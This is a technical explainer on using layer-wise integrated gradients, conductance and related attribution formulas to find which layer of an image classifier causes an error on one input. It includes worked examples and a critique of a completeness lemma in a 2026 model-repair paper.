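# Using layer-wise integrated gradients to find which layer is responsible for a model's error on one input

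## Background: clean and corrupted inputs, hidden layers and integrated gradients

Layer-wise integrated gradients locates the part of a neural network responsible for a failure on one input. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The method compares two versions of the same input, one that the network handles well and one that causes the failure. For each layer, it divides the difference between the two outputs among the layer's numbers, then combines their shares into a single score. It picks the layer with the highest score. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They then repair the chosen layer with a small edit to its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

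Editing one layer takes less labour and computing time than the usual fix for such failures, which is to clean the training data and train the model again. The edit needs only a few clean examples, and in these experiments sometimes only one. But it also requires choosing a layer, and earlier work on editing image classifiers had mostly settled on the last convolutional layer (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image).

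### The two inputs and the prediction gap

Yang and colleagues illustrate the task with a classifier, a network that names the main object in a photo. The classifier correctly labels a photo of an agama, a kind of lizard, but labels the same photo "tench", a freshwater fish, when a small logo is pasted on it. The photo without the logo is the clean input, x, and the photo with the logo is the corrupted input, x̃. Both are lists of pixel values, about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and they differ only where the logo is.

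The hidden layers are between the pixels and the answer. Each one takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The outputs of layer l for input x are its layer features, f_l(x). These features differ between the two photos over a much wider area than the pixels do, because a feature deep in the network depends on a large part of the image.

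The output needs more care. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. The prediction gap, f(x) − f(x̃), is only defined once somebody has chosen one number out of all these to be f. The choice can change the picture a good deal, as some invented logits show:

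| Output number | Clean photo | Corrupted photo | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agama logit | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Tench logit | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Agama logit minus tench logit | 7 | −5 | 12 |
| Agama probability, if these were the only classes | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.992 |

In this case the logo barely lowers the lizard's score. The error comes almost entirely from a rise in the fish's score, which an explanation of the agama logit alone would not show.

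Researchers disagree about whether to explain a model's logits or its probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for probabilities. Adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but if that quantity varies with the input, it changes how each logit responds to each pixel. Two networks that always output the same probabilities could therefore get different explanations when logits are used. Logits also don't reflect the competition between classes. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), an explanation of the "tiger cat" logit highlighted the boxer dog in a photo of a cat and a dog.

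The evidence closest to the present task supports the opposite choice. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested nine explanation methods on classifiers with planted logos. Methods of the integrated-gradients family found the logo better when they explained logits, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. A compromise is to explain the difference between two logits, as *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does for pairs of classes. Subtraction cancels any quantity common to all the logits, and when a photo's prediction flips from agama to tench, the difference reflects changes in both logits. Yang and colleagues (2026) write only f(x) − f(x̃), without specifying whether f is a logit or a probability, so anyone who repeats the method has to choose.

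### Three kinds of failure

The lizard is an example of a planted trigger, also called a neural Trojan or backdoor. Someone with access to the training data pastes the logo on a few photos and changes their labels to a target class. Yang and colleagues did this to 0.1% of the ImageNet training photos. The resulting network was still 69% accurate overall, but it gave the target label to 87% of the test photos with the logo.

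In a spurious correlation, the labels stay correct. Yang and colleagues pasted the logo on 60% of the training photos of one class, and the network then recognised that class in 92% of the photos with the logo and 81% of those without it. The network usually classifies the corrupted photo correctly, but it relies partly on a cue that has nothing to do with the object. The prediction gap for the correct class will tend to be negative, because the logo raises that class's score. Such cues can also get into a dataset by accident. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear next to some benign lesions but never next to malignant ones. A network trained on this collection scored 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on clean ones. These photographs had no clean versions, so the researchers made them by hand, covering each patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the image.

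This reliance causes errors when the cue appears with the wrong class. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the unrepaired network was 87.7% accurate overall but only 62.9% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background.

Feature leakage differs from the other cases. The term comes from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), who built images by stacking two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten digit and one with a fixed, meaningless pattern. Yang and colleagues describe the networks trained on these images as relying on the meaningless block, but the original experiments do not support this description very well. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the meaningless block to zero, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. The leakage was in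 the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The gradient was large in the meaningless block because the digit appears in that position in other images, and the effect went away when the researchers fixed the digit at the top of every image. Leakage may therefore be a defect of the explanation more than of the network, which is a problem for a method that itself uses gradients.

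Of the three failures, only the planted trigger makes the answer wrong. With spurious correlations and leakage, the answer is normally right, and the complaint is that the network uses an irrelevant cue. This complaint is well supported for spurious correlations but doubtful for leakage.

### Integrated gradients

An attribution method divides a change in output among the features of the input. Integrated gradients does so by adding up small changes. Draw a straight line from the corrupted photo to the clean one. A point on the line is x̃ + α(x − x̃), where α runs from 0 to 1, so that moving along the line amounts to fading out the logo. A small step dα changes pixel i by (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)dα. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ gives the change in output per unit of change in that pixel, with the other pixels held still. For a small enough step the effects of the pixels simply add, and the output changes by

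df = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) dα.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) starts from the same identity. All the steps together must make up the whole change from f(x̃) to f(x). Collecting the terms that belong to pixel i gives that pixel's attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα.

A pixel's integrated gradient is the change in that pixel times the average gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the method this form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and noted that economists had long used the same integral to divide the cost of a joint project.

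The derivation implies that the attributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x̃), a property called completeness. For example, if the inputs to f(a, b) = a × b go from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the output rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. The gradient with respect to a is the current value of b, which averages 1.5 along the line. Since a grows by 2, its attribution is 3. The gradient with respect to b is the current value of a, which averages 2, and b grows by 1, so its attribution is 2. The total is 5, which matches the change in output. Using only the gradients at the end of the line would have given 4 + 3 = 7, and using only those at the start would have given 2 + 1 = 3.

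A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate it within 5%. They advise users to compare the total of the attributions with the actual change in output and to add points if the two don't match.

Completeness checks the arithmetic and not much more. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, as the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to a, because a is the smaller number all along the line between those points. Another respectable method, which changes the variables one at a time and averages over both orders, assigns one half to each. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1, so both methods satisfy completeness here. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, lists several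 methods that differ in their path or starting point, and all of them satisfy completeness.

The starting point of the line is the baseline. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which represents the absence of anything to recognise, and the attributions then account for the whole score. Here the baseline is the corrupted input, so the attributions account only for the difference that the logo makes. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) points out that changing the baseline changes the total being explained, while changing the route between fixed endpoints only moves credit from one feature to another. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against baselines with misleading content of their own, because traces of it end up in the attributions, but in this application the aim is to find those traces.

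### Why one gradient is not enough

Taking the gradient only at the clean photo would be simpler, but it can miss an input's effect if the output has levelled off, or saturated, by the end of the line. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies that average of one half by the distance of 2 to get the correct attribution of 1.

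Real networks saturate too. In an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brightened thirty photos step by step from black to normal and recorded the output of an ImageNet classifier. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photo, and for most it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and hidden-layer activations levelled off as well. For one photo of a camera, the largest gradients at full brightness lay mostly outside the camera. Blacking out parts of that surrounding area left the label unchanged and raised its probability from 0.994 to 0.997.

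Averaging gradients along the line solves the problem of a zero gradient but adds some noise. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) splits the line at the point where the logit has made 90% of its rise. For one classifier, that point came on average 28% of the way along. The long flat stretch after it accounted for only a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions were about two and a half times as large in overall size as those from the first stretch, with positive and negative values mostly cancelling in the sum. When the researchers tested the attributions by blanking out pixels, those from the flat stretch were also worse at identifying which pixels mattered. The line in these experiments started from a grey image, so the figures do not carry over directly to a line along which a logo fades, but a network that switches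 abruptly from tench to agama could well have flat stretches on both sides of the switch.

### From pixels to layers

Integrated gradients is of little use when applied to the pixels of the lizard photo, because any pixel with the same value in both photos has xᵢ − x̃ᵢ = 0 and so gets an attribution of exactly zero. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage in medical imaging, where they compare a diseased scan with a generated healthy version of it and want the attributions to fall on the disease. In the lizard photo, however, the attributions can only fall on the pasted logo, whose position we already know. They don't show which stage of the computation causes the model to predict a fish when the logo is present.

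Yang and colleagues therefore apply integrated gradients inside the network as well. They run both photos through the network and measure the prediction gap, then attribute that gap at every hidden layer to the layer's features instead of the pixels. They combine each layer's attributions with the direction in which a weight edit would change that layer, and reduce the result to one number, the layer score. They suspect the layer with the highest score of causing the error, so they edit it and measure the gap again. If too much of the gap remains, they score all the layers again, so one repair may change several layers.

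## Attributing the gap to the features of one layer

As the logo fades at a steady rate, the pixels under it also change at a steady rate, so a pixel's attribution is its total change multiplied by its average gradient. The features of a hidden layer change unevenly. One may stay at zero until the logo is half gone and then rise quickly, while another rises and falls back. Because a hidden feature's gradient and rate of change both vary along the line, there is more than one reasonable way to combine them. Researchers use at least four quantities, and the choice between them can change which feature in a layer appears to matter most.

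For one feature in one layer, let h(α) be the feature's value when the input is x̃ + α(x − x̃), so that h(0) is its value for the corrupted photo and h(1) is its value for the clean one. Let g(α) be the gradient of the output with respect to that feature at the same input.

A made-up network with a single input t shows the differences. The corrupted input is t = 0 and the clean input is t = 2. The hidden layer has two features, a = t² and b = t, and the output is a × b, which rises from 0 to 8. The output's gradient with respect to each feature is the value of the other feature, so along the line from t = 0 to t = 2 it averages 1 for a and 1.33 for b.

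| Quantity | Where the line runs | What multiplies the gradient | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal influence | Between the two inputs | Nothing | 1 | 1.33 |
| Endpoint-difference attribution | Between the two inputs | The feature's total change | 4 | 2.67 |
| Conductance | Between the two inputs | The feature's change in each small step | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Activation-space layer IG | Between the layer's two feature vectors | The feature's total change | 4 | 4 |

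Internal influence ranks b above a, endpoint-difference attribution and conductance rank a above b, and activation-space layer IG puts them level.

### Internal influence

Internal influence is the averaged gradient and nothing else:

∫₀¹ g(α) dα.

The idea comes from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018). The paper's definition is more general because it averages the gradient over any collection of inputs the user chooses, such as one photo, all photos of a class, or the points on a line between a baseline and an input. Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, implements the version that averages along the line.

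The measure, averaged over a class, is good at finding features that the network uses to recognise that class. Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 features in an ImageNet classifier, kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence on one class, and set the rest to zero. For the class "chainsaw", the original network recognised 14% of the photos and the cut-down network recognised 71%. When they chose the features by average activation instead, the figure was 21%. However, they tuned the number of features to get the best result.

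Internal influence can have the wrong sign when it is used to measure what a feature contributed to a change in output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a network whose only hidden feature is h = −x and whose output is h itself. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, and h must be responsible for the whole change. But the gradient of the output with respect to h is +1 everywhere, so the internal influence is +1. The sign is wrong because the formula leaves out the direction in which h moved.

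The same thing would happen with a feature that detects the logo and pushes the network towards "tench". If f is the agama logit minus the tench logit, the gradient of f with respect to this feature is negative. Fading out the logo lowers the feature, which raises f, so the feature's contribution to closing the gap is positive even though its internal influence is negative.

Leino and colleagues argue that this is not a defect, because an influence measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, and sensitivities need not add up to the change in output. They point to cooperative game theory, which has two standard indices of voting power. Only one of them satisfies completeness, and the better choice depends on how independently the voters behave. This is a fair defence of internal influence as a general tool, but it doesn't help much here. The prediction gap is a definite amount to be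 divided among the features, and a feature whose value never changes as the logo fades can have a large influence without accounting for any of the gap.

### Endpoint-difference attribution

The simplest remedy is to multiply the averaged gradient by the feature's total change:

(h(1) − h(0)) · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα.

Yang and colleagues use this formula, which has the same form as ordinary integrated gradients with a feature in place of a pixel. It gives the right answer of −1 in the small network above. However, the factor in front comes from the layer's features, while the gradients are averaged along the line between the two photos. Because of this mismatch, the attributions in the example with a and b sum to 6.67 instead of 8, so completeness does not automatically carry over from pixels to features.

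The formula takes little compute. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works back from the output through every layer, so a single pass at one point on the line gives g for all the features in all the layers. With 50 points, 50 passes are enough for the whole network, however many layers we examine. The method already runs the two photos through the network, which gives the feature values h(0) and h(1).

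Yang and colleagues use only two points. In their sum as printed, these are the halfway point and the clean photo, so the sum leaves out the gradient at the corrupted photo. In the example with a and b, two points give attributions of 6 and 5, while the full integral gives 4 and 2.67. Using two points can also make an attribution too low. If the input to the earlier saturating function, which levels off at 1, moves from 0 to 4, both points fall on the flat part, and the attribution is zero even though the output has risen by 1.

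Yang and colleagues justify using two points by citing recent work on Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces a full sum with a few randomly drawn points. The resulting random errors shrink when averaged over many images, but a repair based on a single pair of photos doesn't allow such averaging. They state that two points maintain accuracy but don't compare the results with those from a larger number, which would be worth doing when repeating the method.

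### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues took a different route. They started from the attribution of each pixel and asked how much of it flows through a given hidden feature. A pixel changes the feature, and the feature changes the output, so the chain rule gives the flow from pixel i as the product of two gradients. Adding up over all pixels gives the conductance of the feature:

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα.

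This form of the calculation takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of every feature with respect to every pixel. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) suggest in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that standard software is built for one output and many inputs, whereas here each feature is an output. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled badly, so they limited one of their main experiments to 100 images.

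A few months later, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that most of this work is unnecessary. Their proof takes three steps. On a straight line, pixel i moves at the constant rate dxᵢ/dα = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, so the factor in front of the integral can be replaced by that rate. Being constant, it can also move inside the integral, and so can the sum over pixels:

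∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · [ Σᵢ (∂h/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) ] dα.

The bracket now contains the effect of each moving pixel on the feature, added up over all the pixels. By the chain rule this is just the rate at which the feature itself changes, dh/dα. What remains is

∫₀¹ g(α) · (dh/dα) dα.

The pixels no longer appear in the formula for conductance, which is now an integral over the layer's features along the curve they trace as the photo moves in a straight line. At each small step, the formula multiplies the gradient by the distance the feature moves in that step. Endpoint-difference attribution instead averages the gradient first, then multiplies it by the feature's total change from start to end.

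For the computer, Shrikumar and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over n equal steps:

Σₖ g(k/n) · [h(k/n) − h((k − 1)/n)], for k = 1 to n.

Running the network at the points on the line already produces all the values conductance needs, so it takes about as much computation as endpoint-difference attribution. Captum uses nearly the same sum but takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. With many steps, the choice hardly matters. For feature a in the example, whose exact conductance is 5.33, 50 equal steps give 5.41 with gradients from the end of each step and 5.25 with gradients from the start. With two steps, the results are 7 and 3, respectively.

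Conductance and endpoint-difference attribution differ by the covariance, over the points on the line, between the gradient g and the feature's speed dh/dα. If either g or dh/dα is constant, the covariance is zero and the two attributions agree. They always agree for ordinary integrated gradients, because pixels move at constant speed. They also agree for a first convolutional layer before its nonlinear function, because those features are weighted sums of pixels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) accepts a close variant of endpoint-difference attribution as a reasonable approximation to conductance when the feature moves in roughly equal steps.

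There is less reason to expect this deeper in the network. If the prediction flips from "tench" to "agama" partway through the fade, the features may well change fastest where the gradients are steepest. The covariance is then positive for features whose change has the same sign as their gradient, and endpoint-difference attribution assigns them less than conductance does.

Conductance and endpoint-difference attribution also differ on features that rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a hidden feature, unlike a pixel, need not move in one direction during the fade. Suppose a feature rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the fade, where the gradient is 1, and returns to 0 in the second half, where the gradient is 2. Its conductance is 1 − 2 = −1, but its endpoint-difference attribution is 0 because it starts and ends at the same value.

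Which answer is better depends on the purpose. If the aim is to account for every change in output along the path from baseline to input, the feature contributed and should receive attribution. If the aim is to compare the two photos, a feature with the same value in both seems unlikely to have caused the error. The axioms behind integrated gradients don't determine which answer is better. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the usual axioms fail to single out methods with one-directional paths. To single them out, they had to add the requirement that an output which never decreases from baseline to input should produce no negative attributions. Conductance can violate this requirement, as the feature with −1 shows. Dhamdhere and colleagues claim only that their definition of conductance is mathematically natural.

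They also use a small network to argue against a popular shortcut, which multiplies a feature's activation by its gradient at the actual input and skips the line altogether. Let the hidden feature equal the input, and let the output be zero until the feature reaches 1 and then rise one for one. For an input of 1.1 the output is 0.1. The gradient there is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so the shortcut credits the feature with 1.1, eleven times the whole output. Conductance counts only the last stretch of the line, where the gradient is not zero, and gives 0.1. (The paper prints an input slightly below 1, where the gradient would be zero, but the argument needs one slightly above.)

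### Activation-space layer IG

One can also forget about the pixels from the start, treat the layer's features as if they were the input, and draw a straight line between the two feature vectors. With H(0) for the layer's full list of features on the corrupted photo and H(1) for the list on the clean one, the attribution of a single feature is

(h(1) − h(0)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h, evaluated at the features H(0) + α(H(1) − H(0)), dα.

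This is ordinary integrated gradients applied to the part of the network above the layer. The multiplier is the same as in endpoint-difference attribution, but the gradients are now taken along the line between those endpoints. That line can pass through combinations of features that may never occur. In the example, its midpoint has a = 2 and b = 1, which no input produces because a always equals b².

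Captum implements this quantity as LayerIntegratedGradients. It first runs both inputs through the network once to record the layer's features. It then runs the network on the actual input, the clean photo, 50 times by default, each time replacing the layer's output with a different point on the line. Every run recomputes the layers below and discards the result. Any route around the layer, such as a skip connection, still carries values from the clean photo.

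Each layer also has its own line, so layers cannot share passes. Captum warns users not to request two layers at once if one feeds into the other. Scoring eight successive layers with 50 points each takes 400 passes, compared with 50 for any of the quantities whose line runs between the photos.

The method names can mislead anyone who wants to repeat this work. Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients integrates along a different path from the method of Yang and colleagues, although its name suggests they are the same. Shrikumar and colleagues call their fast version of conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients", but Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* uses that phrase for the attribution of a hidden feature's own value to the pixels. Captum has no ready-made function for endpoint-difference attribution. The closest option is to multiply its internal influence by the difference between the two sets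 of features.

### Early tests against ablation

The usual way to test such scores is ablation, switching a feature off and measuring how much the output changes. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this in 2018 on a GoogLeNet classifier trained on ImageNet. They scored each filter by summing the attributions of its features across all positions in the image. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit. They did the same for the rival measures, and later repeated the test on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

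| Measure | Correlation with ablation, ImageNet | Correlation with ablation, reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The correlation for internal influence is negative because the method makes the same sign error in this real network as in the tiny one. The numbers that represent words in the review model are mostly negative, and internal influence leaves them out of the calculation.

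Conductance ranks second to gradient times activation, the shortcut it was meant to improve on, as Dhamdhere and colleagues had warned. Switching off one filter alone is close to measuring a gradient at the actual input, so the test favours a method that uses that gradient. In a different test, the researchers chose a few filters by each measure and trained a simple classifier on them to tell five classes apart. With five filters, average accuracy over four sets of classes was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 49% for internal influence. With twenty filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only 88% to 84%.

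Conductance outperformed internal influence more clearly when several filters were switched off together. Switching off filters in order of conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran their own comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline. They picked the 10% of a layer's features that differed most from their baseline values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of their attributions. In the first convolutional layer, the average error of conductance was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100. In the second, it was 255.5 and 255.7. Using 100 steps instead of 10 did not reduce the error in either layer, but it nearly doubled the running time,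 from 564 to 1,083 seconds.

This is poor evidence for using two points on ImageNet. A single gradient multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline did just as well as conductance, with errors of 457.3 and 255.3, and took 14 seconds. The most likely reason is that this small network's gradients hardly changed along the line, so one point was as good as a hundred. If so, most of the error must come from the ablation itself, which leaves the line by resetting only some features. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the same may not hold elsewhere, and they advise against the single gradient in most cases because of saturation.

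Lundstrom and colleagues later tested conductance on ResNet-152, a much deeper ImageNet classifier. They averaged each feature's conductance over the training images and removed features in order of that average. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-conductance features first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, and removing the lowest first did less damage than removing features at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues think importance is spread evenly there because the network uses that layer to distinguish 1,000 classes.

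### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not shown that any one method is clearly best. In *NeurFlow* (2025), which maps how groups of neurons in image classifiers interact, scores based on integrated gradients gave higher correlations than several other attribution methods, including plain gradients. They were about level with Gradient SHAP, which evaluates gradients at randomly chosen points between baseline and input, so using random points can work. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) criticises activation times gradient as noisy when computed at a single input. But in a language-model experiment in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), plain gradients, gradients times input and integrated gradients with five steps all gave similar results, and the researchers chose plain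 gradients to save computing time.

Conductance is still used, for example to compare vision-language models in *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls it arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and describes its omission from recent benchmarks as unfortunate. None of these studies compares conductance with endpoint-difference attribution on pairs of clean and corrupted images, the comparison that would matter most for choosing a layer to repair.

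The most relevant new result comes from *FlyHack* (2026), which studies a vision model wired according to a map of real neural connections. The model is small enough that the researchers could remove each connection in turn and measure the true effect. They did this by setting the connection's signal to zero, to its average, or to its value on a contrasting input. Attributions ranked the important connections highly for all three methods, but their sizes were meaningful only for the method that matched the attribution's baseline.

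This favours the corrupted photo over a black picture as the baseline, because the repair is meant to undo the difference between the two photos, not to remove the image. It also makes the choice among the four quantities important. Several formulas may give much the same list of important features within a layer, but Yang and colleagues compute a layer's score from the sizes of its attributions.

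## The line between the two inputs and what it assumes

The sizes of attributions in different layers need a common measure, because the layers are so unequal. In ResNet-18, one of the classifiers that Yang and colleagues repair, an early layer outputs about 200,000 features and the last convolutional layer about 25,000. They take their common measure from completeness. According to their Lemma 3, the attributions in every layer add up to the same prediction gap:

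Σⱼ Mⱼ = f(x) − f(x̃),

where Mⱼ is the endpoint-difference attribution of feature j in whichever layer we pick. If the lemma holds, every layer divides up the same amount, and the layers can be compared "on equal footing".

The small network with features a and b is already a counterexample, since its attributions summed to 6.67 while the output rose by 8. The mistake is in one step of the proof in Yang and colleagues' supplement, which uses the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals. By that theorem, if you multiply the gradient at each small step along a curve by the distance moved in that step, the products add up to the total change in the function. The theorem is sound, and Lundstrom and colleagues use it to show that all path methods satisfy completeness. But it requires each feature's movement to be inside the integral, next to the gradient at the same point. The proof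 replaces that integral with the endpoint-difference formula, which puts the movement outside. This replacement is valid for pixels, which move at a constant rate, but not for most hidden features.

### How far the totals are off

The size of the error follows from the formula and the chain rule. Yang and colleagues do not give this derivation, but it uses only their definitions.

Take a layer that carries the whole signal, with no skip connection around it. As before, hⱼ(α) is the value of feature j at a point on the line and gⱼ(α) is the gradient of the output with respect to it. Write hⱼ′ for the feature's speed, dhⱼ/dα. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σⱼ gⱼhⱼ′, so the whole gap is

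f(x) − f(x̃) = Σⱼ ∫₀¹ gⱼ hⱼ′ dα.

Each integral is the conductance of feature j. It is also the average of a product, so it equals the product of the two averages, which is Mⱼ, plus their covariance, which is positive when gⱼ and hⱼ′ tend to be large together. Therefore

f(x) − f(x̃) − Σⱼ Mⱼ = Σⱼ Cov(gⱼ, hⱼ′).

Lemma 3 misses the gap by the sum of these covariances. It is exact if the features change at constant speed, or if the network above the layer is linear on the path, so that the gradients stay constant. (The covariances of different features could also cancel, but then the total would be right and the individual attributions still wrong.)

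The two conditions are easiest to meet at the ends of the network. ResNets use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. As the logo fades, a feature's speed changes only when a unit at or below its layer switches on or off, and its gradient changes only when a unit above the layer does. The first convolutional layer, taken before its ReLU, has no ReLUs below it, and the last hidden layer has none above it because it feeds straight into the weighted sums that produce the logits. The lemma therefore holds exactly at both layers, provided that f is a logit or a difference of logits. If f is a probability, the softmax above the last layer makes the gradient there change along the path too. In the middle layers, both the speeds and the gradients can jump, so the covariance can grow.

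### A worked example

Consider a network with one number at each stage: an input u, a hidden feature h = u², and an output f = h². As u goes from 0 to 1, the output also goes from 0 to 1, so the gap is 1. The endpoint-difference formula gives these totals:

| Stage | Gradient of the output | Average along the line | Change | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input u | 4u³ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden feature h | 2h = 2u² | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
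| Output f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The signal passes only through h, so h must account for the whole change, but the formula misses a third of it. The missing third is the covariance between the gradient, 2u², and the feature's speed, 2u. Both grow along the line, so the feature moves fastest where the gradient is largest, while the formula multiplies all of its movement by the average gradient. Conductance gives the whole change, ∫ 2u² · 2u du = 1, and so does activation-space layer IG, ∫ 2h dh = 1.

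The total can also be too large. If the output is 2h − h², which also rises from 0 to 1 but flattens towards the end, the total at h is 4/3. The error is largest when a feature switches abruptly. Suppose a feature stays at 0 for the first 40% of the fade, climbs steadily to 1 by the halfway point and remains there. Suppose also that the output depends on it through the S-shaped curve 3h² − 2h³, which is flat at both ends. The output rises by 1, but the gradient is zero for nine-tenths of the fade, so the formula credits the feature with only a tenth of that rise.

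The speed of the fade can also affect the total. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which draws paths through real genetic data, points out that traversing a fixed path on a different schedule leaves its line integral unchanged. Endpoint-difference attribution can change with the schedule because it is not a line integral over the layer's features. In the example, with the same network, inputs and route, the total at h becomes 1 if u follows √α instead of α, and drops to 0.4 if u follows α².

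The same formula is also used on language models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compare it with conductance in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They object that it weights every gradient equally, regardless of how far the feature moves at that point, and prove that it can rank features in the wrong order. Their criterion is that when an output is a sum of separate branches, one branch should score higher than another if freezing it at its corrupted value changes the output more. Conductance always meets this criterion, but endpoint-difference attribution does not always do so. Suppose the earlier example gains a second branch, so that the output is h² + 0.8k, with h = u² as before and k = u. Freezing h changes the output by 1 and freezing k changes it by 0.8, and conductance gives exactly those scores. Endpoint-difference attribution reverses the order, giving 0.67 to h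 and 0.8 to k.

These problems are easy to fix by replacing the formula in Lemma 3 with conductance. The lemma then becomes true because, as Shrikumar and colleagues state, the conductances in any hidden layer add up to the full change in output. Wu and colleagues regard the endpoint-difference formula as an approximation to conductance, which explains why it often works. But the lemma doesn't guarantee that the approximation is equally good in every layer, and a method that ranks layers needs it to be.

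### How many points on the line

Yang and colleagues approximate the integral with the gradients at the halfway point and the clean photo. In the worked example, those two gradients with respect to h are 0.5 and 2. Their average gives a total of 1.25 where the exact integral gives 2/3. The other stages are off by different amounts:

| Stage | Exact integral | Points at 1/2 and 1 | Points at 1/4 and 3/4 |
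| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input u | 1 | 2.25 | 0.875 |
| Hidden feature h | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Output f | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-point totals make the input appear more than twice as important as the output. Using the midpoint of each half of the line as the two points takes the same compute and gives totals much closer to the exact integrals.

The choice of points also makes the result depend on the line's direction more than it should. Reversing the line to run from the clean input to the corrupted one changes only the sign of exact attributions. But the two-point sum would then use the halfway point and the corrupted input, and the total at h would have a magnitude of 0.25 instead of 1.25.

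Yang and colleagues support using two points by citing Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. That paper adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage undesirable attributions, such as ones that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. To limit the computation, Erion and colleagues estimate each attribution from a random baseline and a random point on the line between it and the input. They explain that one such draw per example is enough during training because the errors average out over many samples. They use 100 draws for attributions they want to inspect.

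The citation therefore provides little evidence about a single pair of photos, and adding pairs would help less than it does in training. Training uses random points, which give estimates that are correct on average, so more photos bring the overall estimate closer to the true value. The points at one half and one are fixed, and their error is in the same direction whenever the network responds in a similar way, so averaging over twenty pairs would not remove it.

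Single draws had drawbacks even in training. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) note in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that attributions from one draw do not satisfy completeness. They also scored attributions on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, by blurring the least important parts of each image first and recording how high the logit of the correct class stayed. Integrated gradients with 128 steps scored 7.57, one random draw 4.92 and a random ranking 3.68. In a small medical prediction task, the penalty needed about 32 draws to match one that used exact attributions.

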